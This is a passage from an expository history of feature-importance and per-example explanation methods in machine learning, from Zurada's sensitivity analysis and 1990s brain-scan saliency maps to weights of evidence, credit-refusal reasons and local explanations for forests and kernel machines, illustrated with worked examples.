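absolute sensitivity = (1/N) × Σₙ |Sᵢ(n)|

maximum sensitivity = the largest |Sᵢ(n)| over all examples

For the four borrowers, all of these give 1.07 for income and 0.93 for late payments. A plain average would have given late payments zero because the positive and negative values cancel, which is Zurada's reason for taking absolute values. The maximum keeps an input that matters for only a small fraction of the examples from being overlooked, but a few noisy examples can inflate the result.

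Before comparing inputs, Zurada put them on a common scale. For a network with several outputs, he took each input's largest sensitivity over the outputs. He then sorted the inputs by sensitivity. If one gap between consecutive values was clearly larger than all the others, he deleted every input below it and retrained the network.

Zurada tested the method on artificial data with known answers. In one test, a network had four inputs and two outputs, and the fourth input affected neither output. The sensitivities correctly showed that this input was unnecessary, and a network without it reached the same accuracy in fewer training cycles. When he deleted an input that the method had marked as necessary, the error stayed near 0.25, compared with a target of 0.001.

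The other test was harder, with 20 inputs, four outputs, 500 examples and noisy data. Two inputs with weak effects ranked below some inputs with no effect, and all the ways of averaging gave the same order. Zurada considered the error acceptable because such weak inputs made little difference at the accuracy he was training for. That is reasonable for deleting inputs, but the error would matter to a researcher who wanted to learn which variables affect the outcome.

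### Automatic relevance determination

MacKay and Neal took another approach in the first half of the 1990s, as part of their work on Bayesian neural networks. Automatic relevance determination estimates the importance of the inputs during training. Each input i has its own penalty αᵢ on the weights that leave it, and training minimises

(β/2) × Σₙ (error on example n)² + Σᵢ (αᵢ/2) × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ²

where β reflects how noisy the outcomes are. A large αᵢ forces all the weights from input i toward zero. In Bayesian terms, 1/αᵢ is the variance that the model expects those weights to have before it sees the data.

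The method chooses the penalties from the data as well. MacKay looked for the values that make the observed outcomes most probable, after averaging over the possible weights. In an approximate version, training alternates between fitting the weights and updating each penalty:

αᵢ = γᵢ ÷ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ²

Here γᵢ is roughly the number of input i's weights that the data determine. If an input doesn't help predict the outcome, its weights shrink, its penalty grows, and the weights shrink further. Neal drew many plausible sets of weights and penalties at random instead of searching for one best set. With either approach, a small penalty indicates a relevant input, provided the inputs are on comparable scales.

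As in Optimal Brain Damage, the calculation of γᵢ uses second derivatives of an error summed over all the examples, so every borrower gets the same α for late payments. Paananen, Andersen and Vehtari (2019) observe in *Uncertainty-aware Sensitivity Analysis Using Rényi Divergences* that a variable's importance in a nonlinear model can differ across the range of the data. A single penalty per input cannot represent this variation.

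### The saliency maps of 1995

Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, described a method that, unlike these, produced a picture, 18 years before the well-known saliency maps for single photographs. They trained networks on positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which measure brain activity indirectly in three dimensions. The networks predicted from a scan what the person in the scanner was doing, and the researchers wanted to see which parts of the brain the predictions relied on.

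They took the word "saliency" from Optimal Brain Damage and applied it to inputs:

saliency of voxel i = training cost without voxel i, after retraining − training cost with all voxels

The training cost totals the squared errors over all the scans, so each voxel gets one number for the whole dataset and the result is a single map. The method follows the same logic as dropping a feature from a regression and refitting it. They wrote that ideally one would measure the loss of accuracy on new scans, but they had too few scans to estimate it well. They considered the training cost good enough for comparing voxels. However, a voxel can gain saliency by helping the network fit noise.

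In *Nonlinear versus Linear Models in Functional Neuroimaging*, Mørch, Hansen and colleagues (1997) used 64 scans, each with 128 × 128 × 48 = 786,432 voxels, of which 34,863 remained after masking. A network that took in every voxel separately would have had far more weights than 64 scans could determine. The researchers therefore subtracted the average scan and described each scan by its position along a small set of basis patterns, with no more patterns than there were scans. This loses no information about the scans. They illustrate why with two points in three-dimensional space, which define a plane together with the origin. The data contain no information about directions outside that plane.

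The network received only the positions along the patterns. To remove a voxel, Mørch and colleagues set its entry in every pattern to zero. Since they had already subtracted the average scan, this amounted to fixing the voxel at its average value.

Following the definition exactly would have required retraining the network 34,863 times, so they kept the weights fixed. They argued that nearby voxels are strongly correlated, so removing one among tens of thousands should hardly change the best weights. They warned that this doesn't hold for networks with few inputs, where retraining is essential.

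The bank's network shows why. Suppose the four borrowers in the table are its whole training set and it fits them exactly. Removing late payments without retraining changes the scores from ±0.96 to ±1.52 and raises the average squared error by 0.31. With retraining, the error does not increase, because income alone separates the borrowers who score 0.96 from those who score −0.96. Removing income raises the error by 0.93 with or without retraining.

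Even without retraining, Mørch and colleagues didn't want to recompute the cost for every voxel, so they used the same kind of expansion as Le Cun and colleagues. Its first-order part, apart from a constant factor, is

saliency of voxel i ≈ Σₙ (error on scan n) × (slope of the output for voxel i on scan n) × (value of voxel i on scan n)

The error is the target minus the output, and the value is the voxel's distance from its average. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is the slope times its distance from the average, so this sum contains each voxel's approximate contribution to each prediction. Multiplying that contribution by the error turns it into an effect on the training loss. The product is positive when the voxel pushes the output toward the target. Summing over the scans combines these effects, so the result no longer shows individual predictions.

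A second-order part adds terms based on squared slopes and values. It would matter most for a network that fits its training data perfectly, because the errors, and therefore the first-order part, would be zero. Some estimates were negative. Mørch and colleagues attributed this to having pruned the network beforehand and treated the negative estimates as zero.

The first experiment used 64 scans of eight people, each scanned eight times while making rapid eye movements at eight different rates. The network predicted the rate from the scan. The largest group of salient voxels was in the visual cortex, at the back of the brain, and the map agreed with earlier analyses of the same data by other methods.

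For three horizontal slices, they also compared the approximations with the actual change in cost. The maps looked almost identical, and the second-order part made no visible difference. But they computed the actual change, like the approximations, without retraining. The comparison therefore supports the expansion but gives little evidence of how close the map is to their definition of saliency.

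The second experiment also used 64 scans of eight people. Each person rested during four scans and touched thumb to fingers during the other four, and the network classified each scan as rest or activity. The most salient voxels lay in the primary sensory-motor cortex, which controls and senses movement.

Mørch and colleagues then made nine datasets by reducing the resolution of a single slice in steps, and repeated the procedure on each. The errors of both approximations fell as the number of voxels grew, and with several thousand voxels the first-order part was enough. This fits their argument that a single voxel matters less when there are many.

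Both maps highlighted regions that a neuroscientist would have expected. This makes the method plausible but is a weak test, because a simpler method could have found the same regions. Later work by Mørch, Hansen and colleagues suggests that with so few scans, the networks may have had no advantage over linear models. On a larger PET dataset with a similar finger task, a linear classifier did better on small training sets, and the networks overtook it only at around 60 scans. The 1995 paper notes that saliency maps are also easy to compute for linear models.

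A single map for eight people also requires aligned scans. In the 1997 study, Mørch, Hansen and colleagues fitted every PET scan to a common reference brain before training.

### Squared gradients in 2002

Kjems, Hansen and colleagues (2002), in *The quantitative evaluation of functional neuroimaging experiments*, based input importance on the predicted probabilities instead of the training cost. They mainly studied how prediction improves as the number of people in a brain-scan study grows, using four PET experiments with training sets of 2 to 16 people. They also presented the "sensitivity map" as a general way to picture brain activity from a statistical model. They used a Gaussian classifier, which describes each class of scans by a bell-shaped distribution, rather than a neural network, but the method works with any model whose class probabilities are smooth.

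Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues (2012), in *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging*, trace this kind of sensitivity analysis back to Zurada and give the 2002 formula as

sensitivity of voxel i = (1/C) × Σ_c (1/N_c) × Σₙ [slope of log p(c | scan n) for voxel i]²

For each scan, the formula takes the slope of the log probability of the scan's own class with respect to the voxel's activity. It squares this slope, averages the squares over the N_c scans in each class c (the inner sum), and then averages the results over the C classes (the outer sum).

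Before they are squared, the slopes for one scan already form a signed map of that scan. Rasmussen and colleagues note that Baehrens and colleagues used the gradient of the probability, while Kjems and colleagues used the gradient of its logarithm. The mathematical difference is small, since the slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p. But Kjems and colleagues wanted a map of the activity that distinguishes two tasks across a group of people, so the map of one scan was only an intermediate result.

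Squaring removed the signs of the slopes, as in Friedman's influence formula. Rasmussen and colleagues later proposed grouping scans with similar activity and similar slopes, then averaging the signed slopes within each group. This gives a few maps per dataset, more than the single map of 2002 but fewer than one per scan.

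## Why the whole dataset was the usual unit

Zurada in 1994 and Kjems and colleagues in 2002 computed a list of sensitivities for every example and then averaged the lists. The Relief algorithm of 1992, which Guyon and Elisseeff describe in their review, also starts from single examples. For each example, it finds the nearest one of the same class and the nearest one of another class, and computes how much the two distances differ along each feature. A feature's score is the average of these differences over the dataset. All three methods produce numbers for single examples, but their inventors used only the dataset-level scores.

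Researchers seldom explained why they measured feature importance across whole datasets, so any account of their reasons relies partly on inference. Plausible reasons include the computation required, shallow models, aligned data, small samples and the purposes of the scores. The evidence is strongest for the purposes and weakest for computation.

### Computing cost

Computing a neural network's gradient for one example takes about as much work as making the prediction. A network with 100 inputs and 10 hidden units multiplies each input by 10 weights to make a prediction, which takes 1,000 multiplications. Backpropagation, the standard training procedure, works backwards from the output to compute how the error would change with each hidden unit and each weight. The same procedure gives the output's slope for every input if it starts from the output instead of the error and goes one step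 further back, which takes roughly another 1,000 multiplications. Anyone who could train a network in 1990 could therefore get the gradient for a single example in one backward pass.

Dataset-level scores took more computation than a single gradient. Averaging the gradient over 64 brain scans requires 64 backward passes. Removing each input in turn and retraining requires a whole training run per input, which Mørch and colleagues called an "immense" task for networks with many inputs. So saving computation can't explain why researchers didn't use the single gradient.

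The amount of computation may help explain why other per-example scores were rare. Dividing one prediction among 10 features by the game-theoretic rule can require the model's output for 1,024 combinations of features, and 30 features have more than a billion combinations. But statisticians who averaged the gains in R² over all orderings worked through the same combinations to get a dataset-level score, and they had to fit a regression for each one. The per-example version takes more computation only because the calculation has to be repeated for each example.

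### Shallow models

Perhaps the models were simple enough for one list of scores to describe how they behaved on every example. Until about 2010, most were shallow, with at most one learned layer between input and output, or used comparable methods such as regression. For a linear regression, a separate list of sensitivities for each example would only repeat the coefficients.

Some later writers also connect interpretation with simple models. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the field back to the linear regressions of the early nineteenth century. They write that statisticians usually made their models interpretable by restricting complexity, or by making assumptions about the data's distribution, before fitting them. *Beyond linear regression* (2022), a paper on models of brain activity, reports a traditional view that linear models are easier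 to interpret than nonlinear ones. Its strictest definition of interpretability, being able to examine individual weights, requires a linear model.

Someone who interprets a model by reading its weights gets one list per model and may never think to ask for another. It is natural to infer that this is why importance scores covered whole datasets, though Molnar and colleagues don't say so. Even for linear models, the inference applies only to sensitivities, because contributions differ from one example to the next.

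For nonlinear models it fails, even if they are shallow. The bank's small network had only one hidden layer, and its sensitivity to late payments ranged from −0.93 to 0.93 over four borrowers. Kernel machines are another example. They have no stack of layers, and make a prediction by comparing the new example x with each training example xₖ:

f(x) = Σₖ αₖ × K(x, xₖ)

K measures how similar two examples are, and αₖ is a weight learned in training. (Some kernel machines also add a constant.) With a common choice of K, the radial basis kernel, similarity falls with distance as exp(−w × distance²). Baehrens and colleagues give the slope for feature j as

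slope = −2w × Σₖ αₖ × K(x, xₖ) × (xⱼ − xₖⱼ)

The slope depends on where x lies relative to every training example. In the simplest case there is one feature and one training example, at 0, with α and w both equal to 1. The prediction is then exp(−x²), a single hump. Its slope is 0.74 at x = −1, zero at the top and −0.74 at x = 1. These slopes average zero, even though this is the only feature the model uses.

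Rasmussen and colleagues also work through the case of a linear kernel, which multiplies the matching features of two examples and adds up the products. With that kernel, f is a linear function, so its slopes are the same everywhere. Depth does not explain why only the linear kernel gives constant sensitivities, because a kernel machine is equally shallow with either kernel.

Researchers were also using models with varying slopes when they computed scores for whole datasets. Several papers in the 2003 special issue on feature selection used support vector machines, the best-known kernel machines. Guyon and Elisseeff describe one paper that trained nonlinear support vector machines and then eliminated features one by one, removing each from all examples at once. At most, habits from linear regression may have carried over to models they no longer suited.

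### When the slopes cancel

The product of two inputs shows what a dataset-level average can lose. Suppose

score = −x₁ × x₂

where each input is either −1 or 1 and all four combinations are equally common. The score is 1 if the inputs differ and −1 if they match. Computer scientists call this pattern "exclusive or", or XOR.

| x₁ | x₂ | Score | Slope for x₁ | Slope for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
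| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean slope is 0 for both inputs, so it doesn't show that they affect the score. The mean squared slope is 1 for both, which shows that they have an effect but not its direction. Averaging the slopes within each class also gives 0, because they are opposite in the two rows with a score of 1 and in the two rows with a score of −1.

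Rasmussen and colleagues created the same problem on purpose with real brain scans. Six people lay in a magnetic resonance scanner while a flickering checkerboard appeared on the left half of a screen, the right half, both halves or neither. Each condition came up 12 times. Each half of the screen mainly activates the visual cortex on the opposite side of the brain, so the two sides of the visual cortex act like x₁ and x₂. After preparation, each scan had 75,257 voxels.

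The researchers trained kernel machines on these scans for two tasks. The first was to tell all four conditions apart, and the second was to separate "left or right" from "both or neither", which is XOR. The classifiers gave the correct class an average probability of 0.92 in the first task and 0.905 in the second.

To see whether a map of sensitivities was reliable, they divided the six people into two groups of three, trained a classifier on each group and correlated the two resulting maps. They did this for all ten possible divisions. A reproducibility of 1 would mean that both groups always gave the same map. These are the results for the XOR task:

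| How the slopes were combined | Number of maps | Shows direction? | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, averaged over all scans and both classes | 1 | No | 0.81 |
| Squared, averaged over each class | 2 | No | 0.76–0.78 |
| Signed, averaged over each class | 2 | Yes | 0.36 |
| Signed, averaged over clusters within each class | 4 | Yes | 0.53–0.61 |

Rasmussen and colleagues attribute the low figure of 0.36 to cancellation, and the results of their first task support this explanation. In that task, signed averages over a class had a reproducibility of 0.69 to 0.80, almost as high as the 0.81 for squared slopes. Both tasks used the same people, scans and type of model, and only the classes differed. Each class in the first task contained a single condition, so its slopes mostly agreed.

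Squaring gave the most reproducible maps for the XOR task, but they were not very informative. The map for all scans looked much like the squared map for the first task. Both highlighted the visual cortex, but neither showed that one classifier distinguished four conditions and the other detected whether exactly one side of the screen was active.

The clusters of scans with similar activity and slopes were a compromise. The algorithm formed them without being given each scan's condition, and tests on held-out data favoured two clusters per class. These clusters matched the conditions almost perfectly. In one, scans from the "right" condition had an average weight of 0.99 and scans from the "left" condition had less than 0.01. The resulting maps also resembled some of the maps from the first task, in which the classifier was given all four conditions. This was an easy case, since the researchers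 had built each class from two distinct conditions. If the slopes varied gradually from person to person, there might be no obvious number of clusters to choose.

Rasmussen and colleagues computed the gradients for each block of stimulation, and they knew that Baehrens and colleagues had proposed presenting such gradients as explanations. But one map per block would have meant 288 maps, 48 for each of six people, and they wanted only a few representative maps to keep the picture of the classifier simple. So at least one group had per-example gradients, understood what averaging does to them and still preferred a summary.

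### Aligned inputs

Dataset-level scores also require aligned inputs, and a small example shows what happens without them. Each image in a dataset has 100 cells, all of them dark (0) except for a single bright patch (1), which is equally likely to be in any cell. The model returns the value of the brightest cell:

score = max(x₁, x₂, …, x₁₀₀)

For any one image, the slope is 1 for the cell with the patch and 0 for the other 99, because making a dark cell slightly brighter doesn't change the maximum. The gradient therefore shows which cell the score came from. But averaged over the dataset, the slope is 1/100 = 0.01 for every cell, so the map is a uniform grey.

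This loss has a different cause from the one in the XOR example. None of the slopes is negative, so nothing cancels, and squaring them before averaging still gives 0.01 everywhere. Permutation importance would be no better, because all the cells have the same role over the dataset and any fair dataset-level score has to rate them equally. The grey map correctly shows that the cells matter equally over the dataset, but it doesn't show that each score depends on a single bright spot.

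Shifting every image so that its patch lies in the middle makes the average slope 1 for the middle cell and 0 for all the others. The model is the same and there are still 100 inputs, but the average now shows what the model responds to because the images are aligned.

Registering brain scans is a shift of this kind. Rasmussen and colleagues registered their scans and then blurred them, which makes small remaining alignment errors matter less. The scans had about 750 times as many inputs as the images with the patch, but a single map for all six people still showed the visual cortex clearly. So a large number of inputs doesn't by itself make dataset-level importance meaningless.

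Documents aren't naturally aligned either, since the third word of one has nothing to do with the third word of another. Guyon and Elisseeff describe the usual solution, a bag of words, which replaces each document with a list of frequencies, one for each word in the vocabulary (typically about 15,000 words after pruning). The same position in every list then represents "loan", wherever the word occurs in the text. In studies of gene activity, each position represents a particular gene. Most of the data researchers worked with was therefore either naturally aligned or aligned during preparation.

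Dataset-level scores require aligned features, but that doesn't explain why people preferred them, because per-example attribution works on aligned data too. Baehrens and colleagues, for example, explained predictions about individual chemical compounds, which they described by counting 142 kinds of molecular substructure. Those features are as well aligned as the columns of a bank's table. Ordinary photographs lack this alignment, which is a strong reason to give up dataset-level scores for them.

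### Small samples

Many of the datasets were small, particularly in brain imaging and studies of gene activity. In *Interpretability in Intelligent Systems A New Concept?*, a look back at brain imaging methods that today's researchers could use, Hansen and Rieger (2019) warn that noise and small samples can together cause large fluctuations in maps of feature importance. A researcher who distrusted the map for one scan might reasonably have averaged the maps for all the scans.

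How much averaging helps depends on where the noise comes from. If the slopes for 64 scans had independent errors, averaging them would make the error eight times smaller, because the error shrinks by the square root of the number of scans. But the slopes all come from one trained model, so errors in the model affect all of them. In a linear model, every scan has the same slopes, so averaging them doesn't reduce the error at all. Only more training data, or a model with fewer parameters, would reduce it.

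The results of Rasmussen and colleagues also show that averaging more scans can make a map less stable. In the XOR task, reproducibility was 0.36 for signed averages over a whole class and 0.53 to 0.61 for averages over the smaller clusters. A direct test of the small-sample explanation would also need the reproducibility of single-scan maps.

Guyon and Elisseeff give a statistical argument for simple scores. Ranking features one at a time is less accurate in principle than searching for the best set of features, but the results vary less from one sample to another, so the ranking is less likely to fit noise. When data are scarce, this stability can be worth the lost accuracy. They also describe repeating a feature selection on many subsamples of the data to see which features keep appearing. Both recommendations concern the choice among dataset-level methods, and neither is an argument against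 explaining a single prediction.

Small samples can't be the general reason researchers worked with whole datasets, because those with plenty of data mostly didn't turn to single cases either. According to Guyon and Elisseeff, text researchers had collections of 5,000 to 800,000 documents and still ranked words over the whole collection. Friedman's two real datasets also had thousands of examples each. Small samples may have encouraged averaging in brain imaging and genetics, where some researchers measured how stable their maps were.

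### What people wanted to know

Baehrens and colleagues nearly state the remaining reason when they contrast their method with earlier ones. Those methods, they write, look for features that are relevant to all the data points, meaning features that allow a small overall prediction error. Their own method explains only the label that the model gave to one data point, whether or not that label was right, so it can explain each prediction of a model even if the model has a large error.

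Zurada was choosing inputs, and the natural quantity to measure for that purpose is the overall error. If he had ranked the inputs separately for each example, he would have had to combine the rankings.

People who wanted to learn about a population also needed a general answer. Guyon and Elisseeff describe how biologists rank genes by how well they separate healthy patients from sick ones. The proteins that the top genes code for may be drug targets or drugs themselves. Checking each candidate takes a lot of laboratory work, and drug companies hope to sell a drug to many patients, so a list of genes for one patient would be of limited use.

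Hansen helped write the 1995, 2002 and 2012 papers on brain maps. According to Hansen and Rieger, statistical parametric mapping was the dominant method in brain imaging when that work began. It produces a three-dimensional map of the voxels with statistically significant activation. They say that neuroscientists found these maps intuitive, and that the people who visualised neural networks tried hard to produce maps that matched them. Mørch and colleagues compared one of their saliency maps with results from statistical parametric mapping on the same scans.

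A test of significance needs many scans, so the maps neuroscientists knew described whole experiments, and a network's map had to do the same if anyone was to compare the two. Hansen and Rieger don't say that this is why there was one map per experiment. Their account also comes more than 20 years after the first of these papers and covers only one field, but it is the most specific reason any participant gives.

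The evidence for purposes is partly circular, because papers on feature selection naturally report the purposes of feature selection. A better test is to compare people who had similar data and models but different questions, and drug research provides a rough example. The biologists who ranked genes wanted drug targets that would work for patients in general. Baehrens and colleagues had in mind chemists who start from one promising compound and have to decide how to change it. The Baehrens group had aligned data and trained a kernel machine on 2,000 compounds, a modest number by the standards of text research. None of the other proposed reasons gives grounds to expect anything but the usual ranking. Yet the group explained predictions for individual compounds, which fit the chemists' question. A single comparison can't settle the matter, but this one suggests that purpose was the main reason.

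That doesn't explain why so few people in machine learning asked about single predictions. Molnar and colleagues say that machine-learning research usually concentrated on predictive performance and left interpretability "underexplored". They use searches and publications containing the phrases "Interpretable Machine Learning" and "Explainable AI" to date the field's rapid growth to about 2015, a few years after deep neural networks became popular. Counting those phrases would miss earlier explanations that went by other names, and Hansen and Rieger argue that research on explaining intelligent systems goes back more than 50 years.

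## Explanations of single cases, 1970s to 2010

Doctors and lenders had to justify decisions about individuals long before "Explainable AI" was a field. A doctor who relies on a computed probability wants to know which of the patient's symptoms produced it. In the United States, a 1976 law entitled rejected loan applicants to the reasons for the refusal. Both professions often used additive scores, in which each symptom or answer adds points to a total, so the list of points explains the score in a single case. Models that don't simply add up their inputs are harder to explain, but several groups had ways of doing it before 2010.

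### Weights of evidence in medicine

Some medical programs of the 1970s worked from rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program that gave advice on treating infections, could explain a conclusion by listing the rules that had led to it. Statistical programs had no rules to list, but they could list weights of evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good had described in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). The weight that a finding gives to a diagnosis is

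weight of evidence = log [P(finding | disease) ÷ P(finding | no disease)]

where P(finding | disease) is the proportion of people with the disease who have the finding. The weight is positive if the finding is more common among people with the disease, and negative if it is less common.

Weights of evidence add up because of Bayes' rule. The odds of a disease are its probability divided by the probability of not having it, and each finding multiplies the odds by the ratio in the brackets. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

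log odds given the findings = log odds before the findings + sum of the weights

This is exact if the findings are independent of one another both among people with the disease and among people without it. A model that assumes this independence is called naive Bayes.

Suppose one in five patients at a clinic has a certain disease, so the odds are 1 to 4 before anyone examines them. Pain at night occurs in 80 per cent of people with the disease and 10 per cent of the others, a ratio of 8. A good appetite occurs in 30 and 60 per cent, a ratio of ½. In base-2 logarithms, where each point doubles the odds, a patient with both findings looks like this:

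| | Effect on the odds | Points | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any findings | 1 to 4 | −2 | 20% |
| Pain at night | × 8 | +3 | 67% |
| Good appetite | × ½ | −1 | 50% |
| Total | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% |

The +3 and −1 are per-example contributions, and the baseline is a patient the doctor knows nothing about yet. A patient without pain at night would have −2.2 points in that row, because the absence of a symptom also counts as evidence.

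The calculation has to use log odds because changes in probability depend on the order of the findings. In the table, pain at night raises the probability by 47 percentage points. If the doctor considers appetite first, the probability falls from 20 to 11 per cent, and pain at night then raises it by only 39 points. Pain at night adds 3 to the log odds in either order.

Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones (1984), in *Statistical and Knowledge-Based Approaches to Clinical Decision-Support Systems*, used weights of evidence for patients with dyspepsia (indigestion). For each patient, they listed the findings for and against a diagnosis in a kind of balance sheet and converted the total weight into a probability. Simply adding the weights can give the wrong total when findings aren't independent. If a questionnaire asks about pain at night twice in different words, naive Bayes counts the same weight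 of +3 twice and raises the patient's probability from 20 to 94 per cent, although the evidence only justifies 67. Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones therefore adjusted the weights by logistic regression, which fits all of them together. This corrects the total, but the division of credit between the two questions is still arbitrary, as it is for correlated features in any regression.

### Leaving out a finding

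In some medical models, such as Bayesian belief networks, the weight of one finding depends on the others. These networks are diagrams in which conditional probabilities link diseases, symptoms and test results. The same test result may be strong evidence in one patient and almost none in another whose condition already has an explanation.

In 1992 Suermondt measured the importance of a finding in such a network by leaving it out and seeing how much the diagnosis changed. Baehrens and colleagues, who call this measure local despite their claim that only decision trees could explain single predictions, give it as

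cost of omitting finding i = Σⱼ P(dⱼ | all findings) × log [P(dⱼ | all findings) ÷ P(dⱼ | all findings except i)]

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the possible diagnoses. The cost is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart.

With both findings, the clinic's patient has a 50 per cent probability of having the disease. Without pain at night, the probability would be 11 per cent, which gives a cost of 0.67 in base-2 logarithms. Without the good appetite, it would be 67 per cent, at a cost of 0.08. Pain at night is therefore the more important finding for this patient. But because the costs are never negative, they don't show that pain at night raises the probability while a good appetite lowers it.

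If two findings carry the same information, leaving out either one does not change the result, as with correlated features in a regression. The formula also works for sets of findings, so a doctor could omit both at once, but someone has to decide which sets to try.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The 1976 law amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, to give rejected applicants a right to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a low credit score is not a sufficient reason. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official *Comment for 1002.9* lets lenders word the refusal as they like. But the reasons must explain the score by naming factors that the scoring system actually used, even if an applicant can't see what a factor such as the age of a car has to do with repaying a loan.

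According to the commentary, a lender can find the reasons by looking for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. The commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

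In this example, the pass mark for the earlier linear score, 2 × income − 3 × late payments, is 4. Applicant C has an income of 3 and two late payments, and so scores 0. Applicants who narrowly passed have, on average, an income of 4 and one late payment.

| | Income | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant C's points | 6 | −6 |
| Average points of all applicants | 10 | −3 |
| C's shortfall from all applicants | 4 | 3 |
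| Average points of those who just passed | 8 | −3 |
| C's shortfall from those who just passed | 2 | 3 |

C's main problem is income when C is compared with all applicants, but late payments when C is compared with those who barely passed. The bank could truthfully give either as the main reason, because the two methods use different baselines. C's shortfalls from the average of all applicants equal the negative contributions that SHAP would later give for a linear model.

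The requirement is still in force, although the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 21 July, changed other parts of the regulation. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule ended liability for practices that are neutral on paper but harm a protected group, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center strongly opposes the rule, but its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* lists the same three major changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. In late August 2026 the commentary on these notices was still on the CFPB's website.

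### Decision trees and additive classifiers

In machine learning, the decision tree was the obvious model that came with an explanation. In the earlier tree for ten borrowers, any of the five who repaid can see from the path that the reasons were few late payments and a sufficient income. One can also calculate how much each answer changed the predicted risk. Half of the ten borrowers defaulted, compared with 17 per cent of the six with few late payments and none of the five who also had a sufficient income. The answer about late payments therefore lowered the predicted risk by 33 percentage points, and the answer about income lowered it by another 17.

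Naive Bayes classifiers were nearly as easy to explain. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives the example of an adult woman travelling third class on the *Titanic*. The model starts from the overall survival rate of 32 per cent and gives her a 67 per cent chance. Her three features must therefore add about 2.1 to the base-2 logarithm of her odds of survival. Being female raises her predicted chance, while travelling third class lowers it and being an adult lowers it slightly. The paper cites work from 1997 that already displayed naive Bayes predictions this way.

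Možina and colleagues (2004), in *Nomograms for Visualization of Naive Bayesian Classifier*, showed a whole model on one page. A nomogram has a line for each feature, with the feature's possible values marked along a scale of points. To explain a prediction, the user finds one person's value on every line, adds up the points and reads the probability from a scale at the bottom. The same chart describes the model for the whole dataset and explains one person's prediction, because a value is worth the same number of points for everyone. In 2005 Jakulin and colleagues drew nomograms for support vector machines, but only in a limited form that relied on linear kernels.

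*Visual Explanation of Evidence in Additive Classifiers* (Poulin et al., 2006) presented a similar display, ExplainD, for any classifier that adds up evidence from its features. It showed the evidence for and against a prediction, and let the user change a value to see how the result would change. Each of these displays contradicts the claim that only decision trees explained single predictions. But the models they explained were already easy to break down by feature, so they are weak evidence that anyone could explain a more complex model.

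### Forests and kernel machines

Breiman's forest software is stronger evidence. The manual that he wrote with Cutler describes an importance score for a single case, which uses the same shuffling as his score for the dataset:

importance of a feature for one case = share of correct votes with the feature intact − share of correct votes with the feature shuffled

In a random forest, only the trees that weren't trained on a case vote on it. Suppose 360 trees vote on a borrower who repaid. If 300 of them predict repayment, but only 240 do so after the software shuffles the income values, income has an importance of about 17 percentage points for that borrower. Robnik-Šikonja (2018) notes that most visualisations of random forests use cases left out of training in this way.

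A tree's vote counts as correct if it matches what really happened, so the score measures how much a feature helps the forest get the case right. If the forest wrongly predicts that a borrower will default, the feature responsible can get a negative score, because shuffling it makes more trees vote correctly. Someone who wants to know why the forest predicted default has to reverse the signs of the scores.

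Two groups also used gradients to explain kernel machines. Golland and colleagues (2005), in *Detection and Analysis of Statistical Differences in Anatomical Shape*, trained support vector machines to distinguish groups of people by the shape of a structure in the brain. For a given shape, they looked for the change that would move it towards the other group with as little irrelevant change as possible. With a radial basis kernel, small steps of the same length count as equal changes whatever their direction, so the best direction is the gradient, along which the output rises fastest. They displayed it as a deformation of the shape. Like the researchers who averaged sensitivities over brain scans, they wanted to learn how the groups differ, but they also examined the direction for a single shape.

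Carlsson and colleagues (2009), in *Interpretation of Nonlinear QSAR Models Applied to Ames Mutagenicity Data*, came even closer to the explanation vectors of Baehrens and colleagues. Their models predicted the results of a standard safety test in drug research, which checks whether a chemical compound causes mutations in bacteria. For each compound, they took the gradient of the model's output and reported the feature with the largest entry as the most important one at that point. They applied this local explanation to two kinds of nonlinear model, support vector machines and random forests. A forest's output changes in jumps, so its gradient has to be approximated using steps of a finite size. They also checked the method on simulated data. The paper appeared in a chemistry journal in the same year as the preprint by Baehrens and colleagues, who used the same kind of mutagenicity data.

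### Removing one feature at a time

A gradient requires a model with slopes, and the other methods so far each suited a particular kind of model. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*, wanted a method that would work for any classifier. It goes as follows:

1. Record the model's predicted probability for the example.
2. Replace one feature with each of its possible values in turn, leaving the other features alone, and average the predictions according to how common each value is.
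3. Subtract the average from the original prediction. The difference is the feature's contribution.
4. Put the feature back and repeat with the next one.

The average stands in for a prediction made without knowing the feature. Retraining the model without the feature is an alternative but takes much longer. One can also subtract log odds instead of probabilities. For a naive Bayes model, which can simply leave a finding out, this again gives Good's weights of evidence, which are +3 and −1 for the clinic's patient.

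Others had similar ideas for neural networks. Féraud and Clérot (2002) varied one input while holding the rest fixed and measured how the output changed for clusters of examples. Lemaire and Féraud did much the same for single examples in 2007, and Lemaire and colleagues published a general method in 2008.

All of these methods change one feature at a time, which causes problems when features interact. Suppose a bank lends only to people who have a sufficient income and no late payments. The model is "x₁ and x₂", where x₁ = 1 means a sufficient income, x₂ = 1 means no late payments, and an output of 1 means a loan. If all four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally common, the average output is 0.25.

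An applicant who fails only on late payments gets a contribution of −0.5 for late payments and 0 for income, which is a sensible explanation. But an applicant who fails on both counts gets 0 for each, because changing either one alone wouldn't have led to a loan. A bank that relied on this method would therefore have no reason to give in its letter to the applicant with the most problems.

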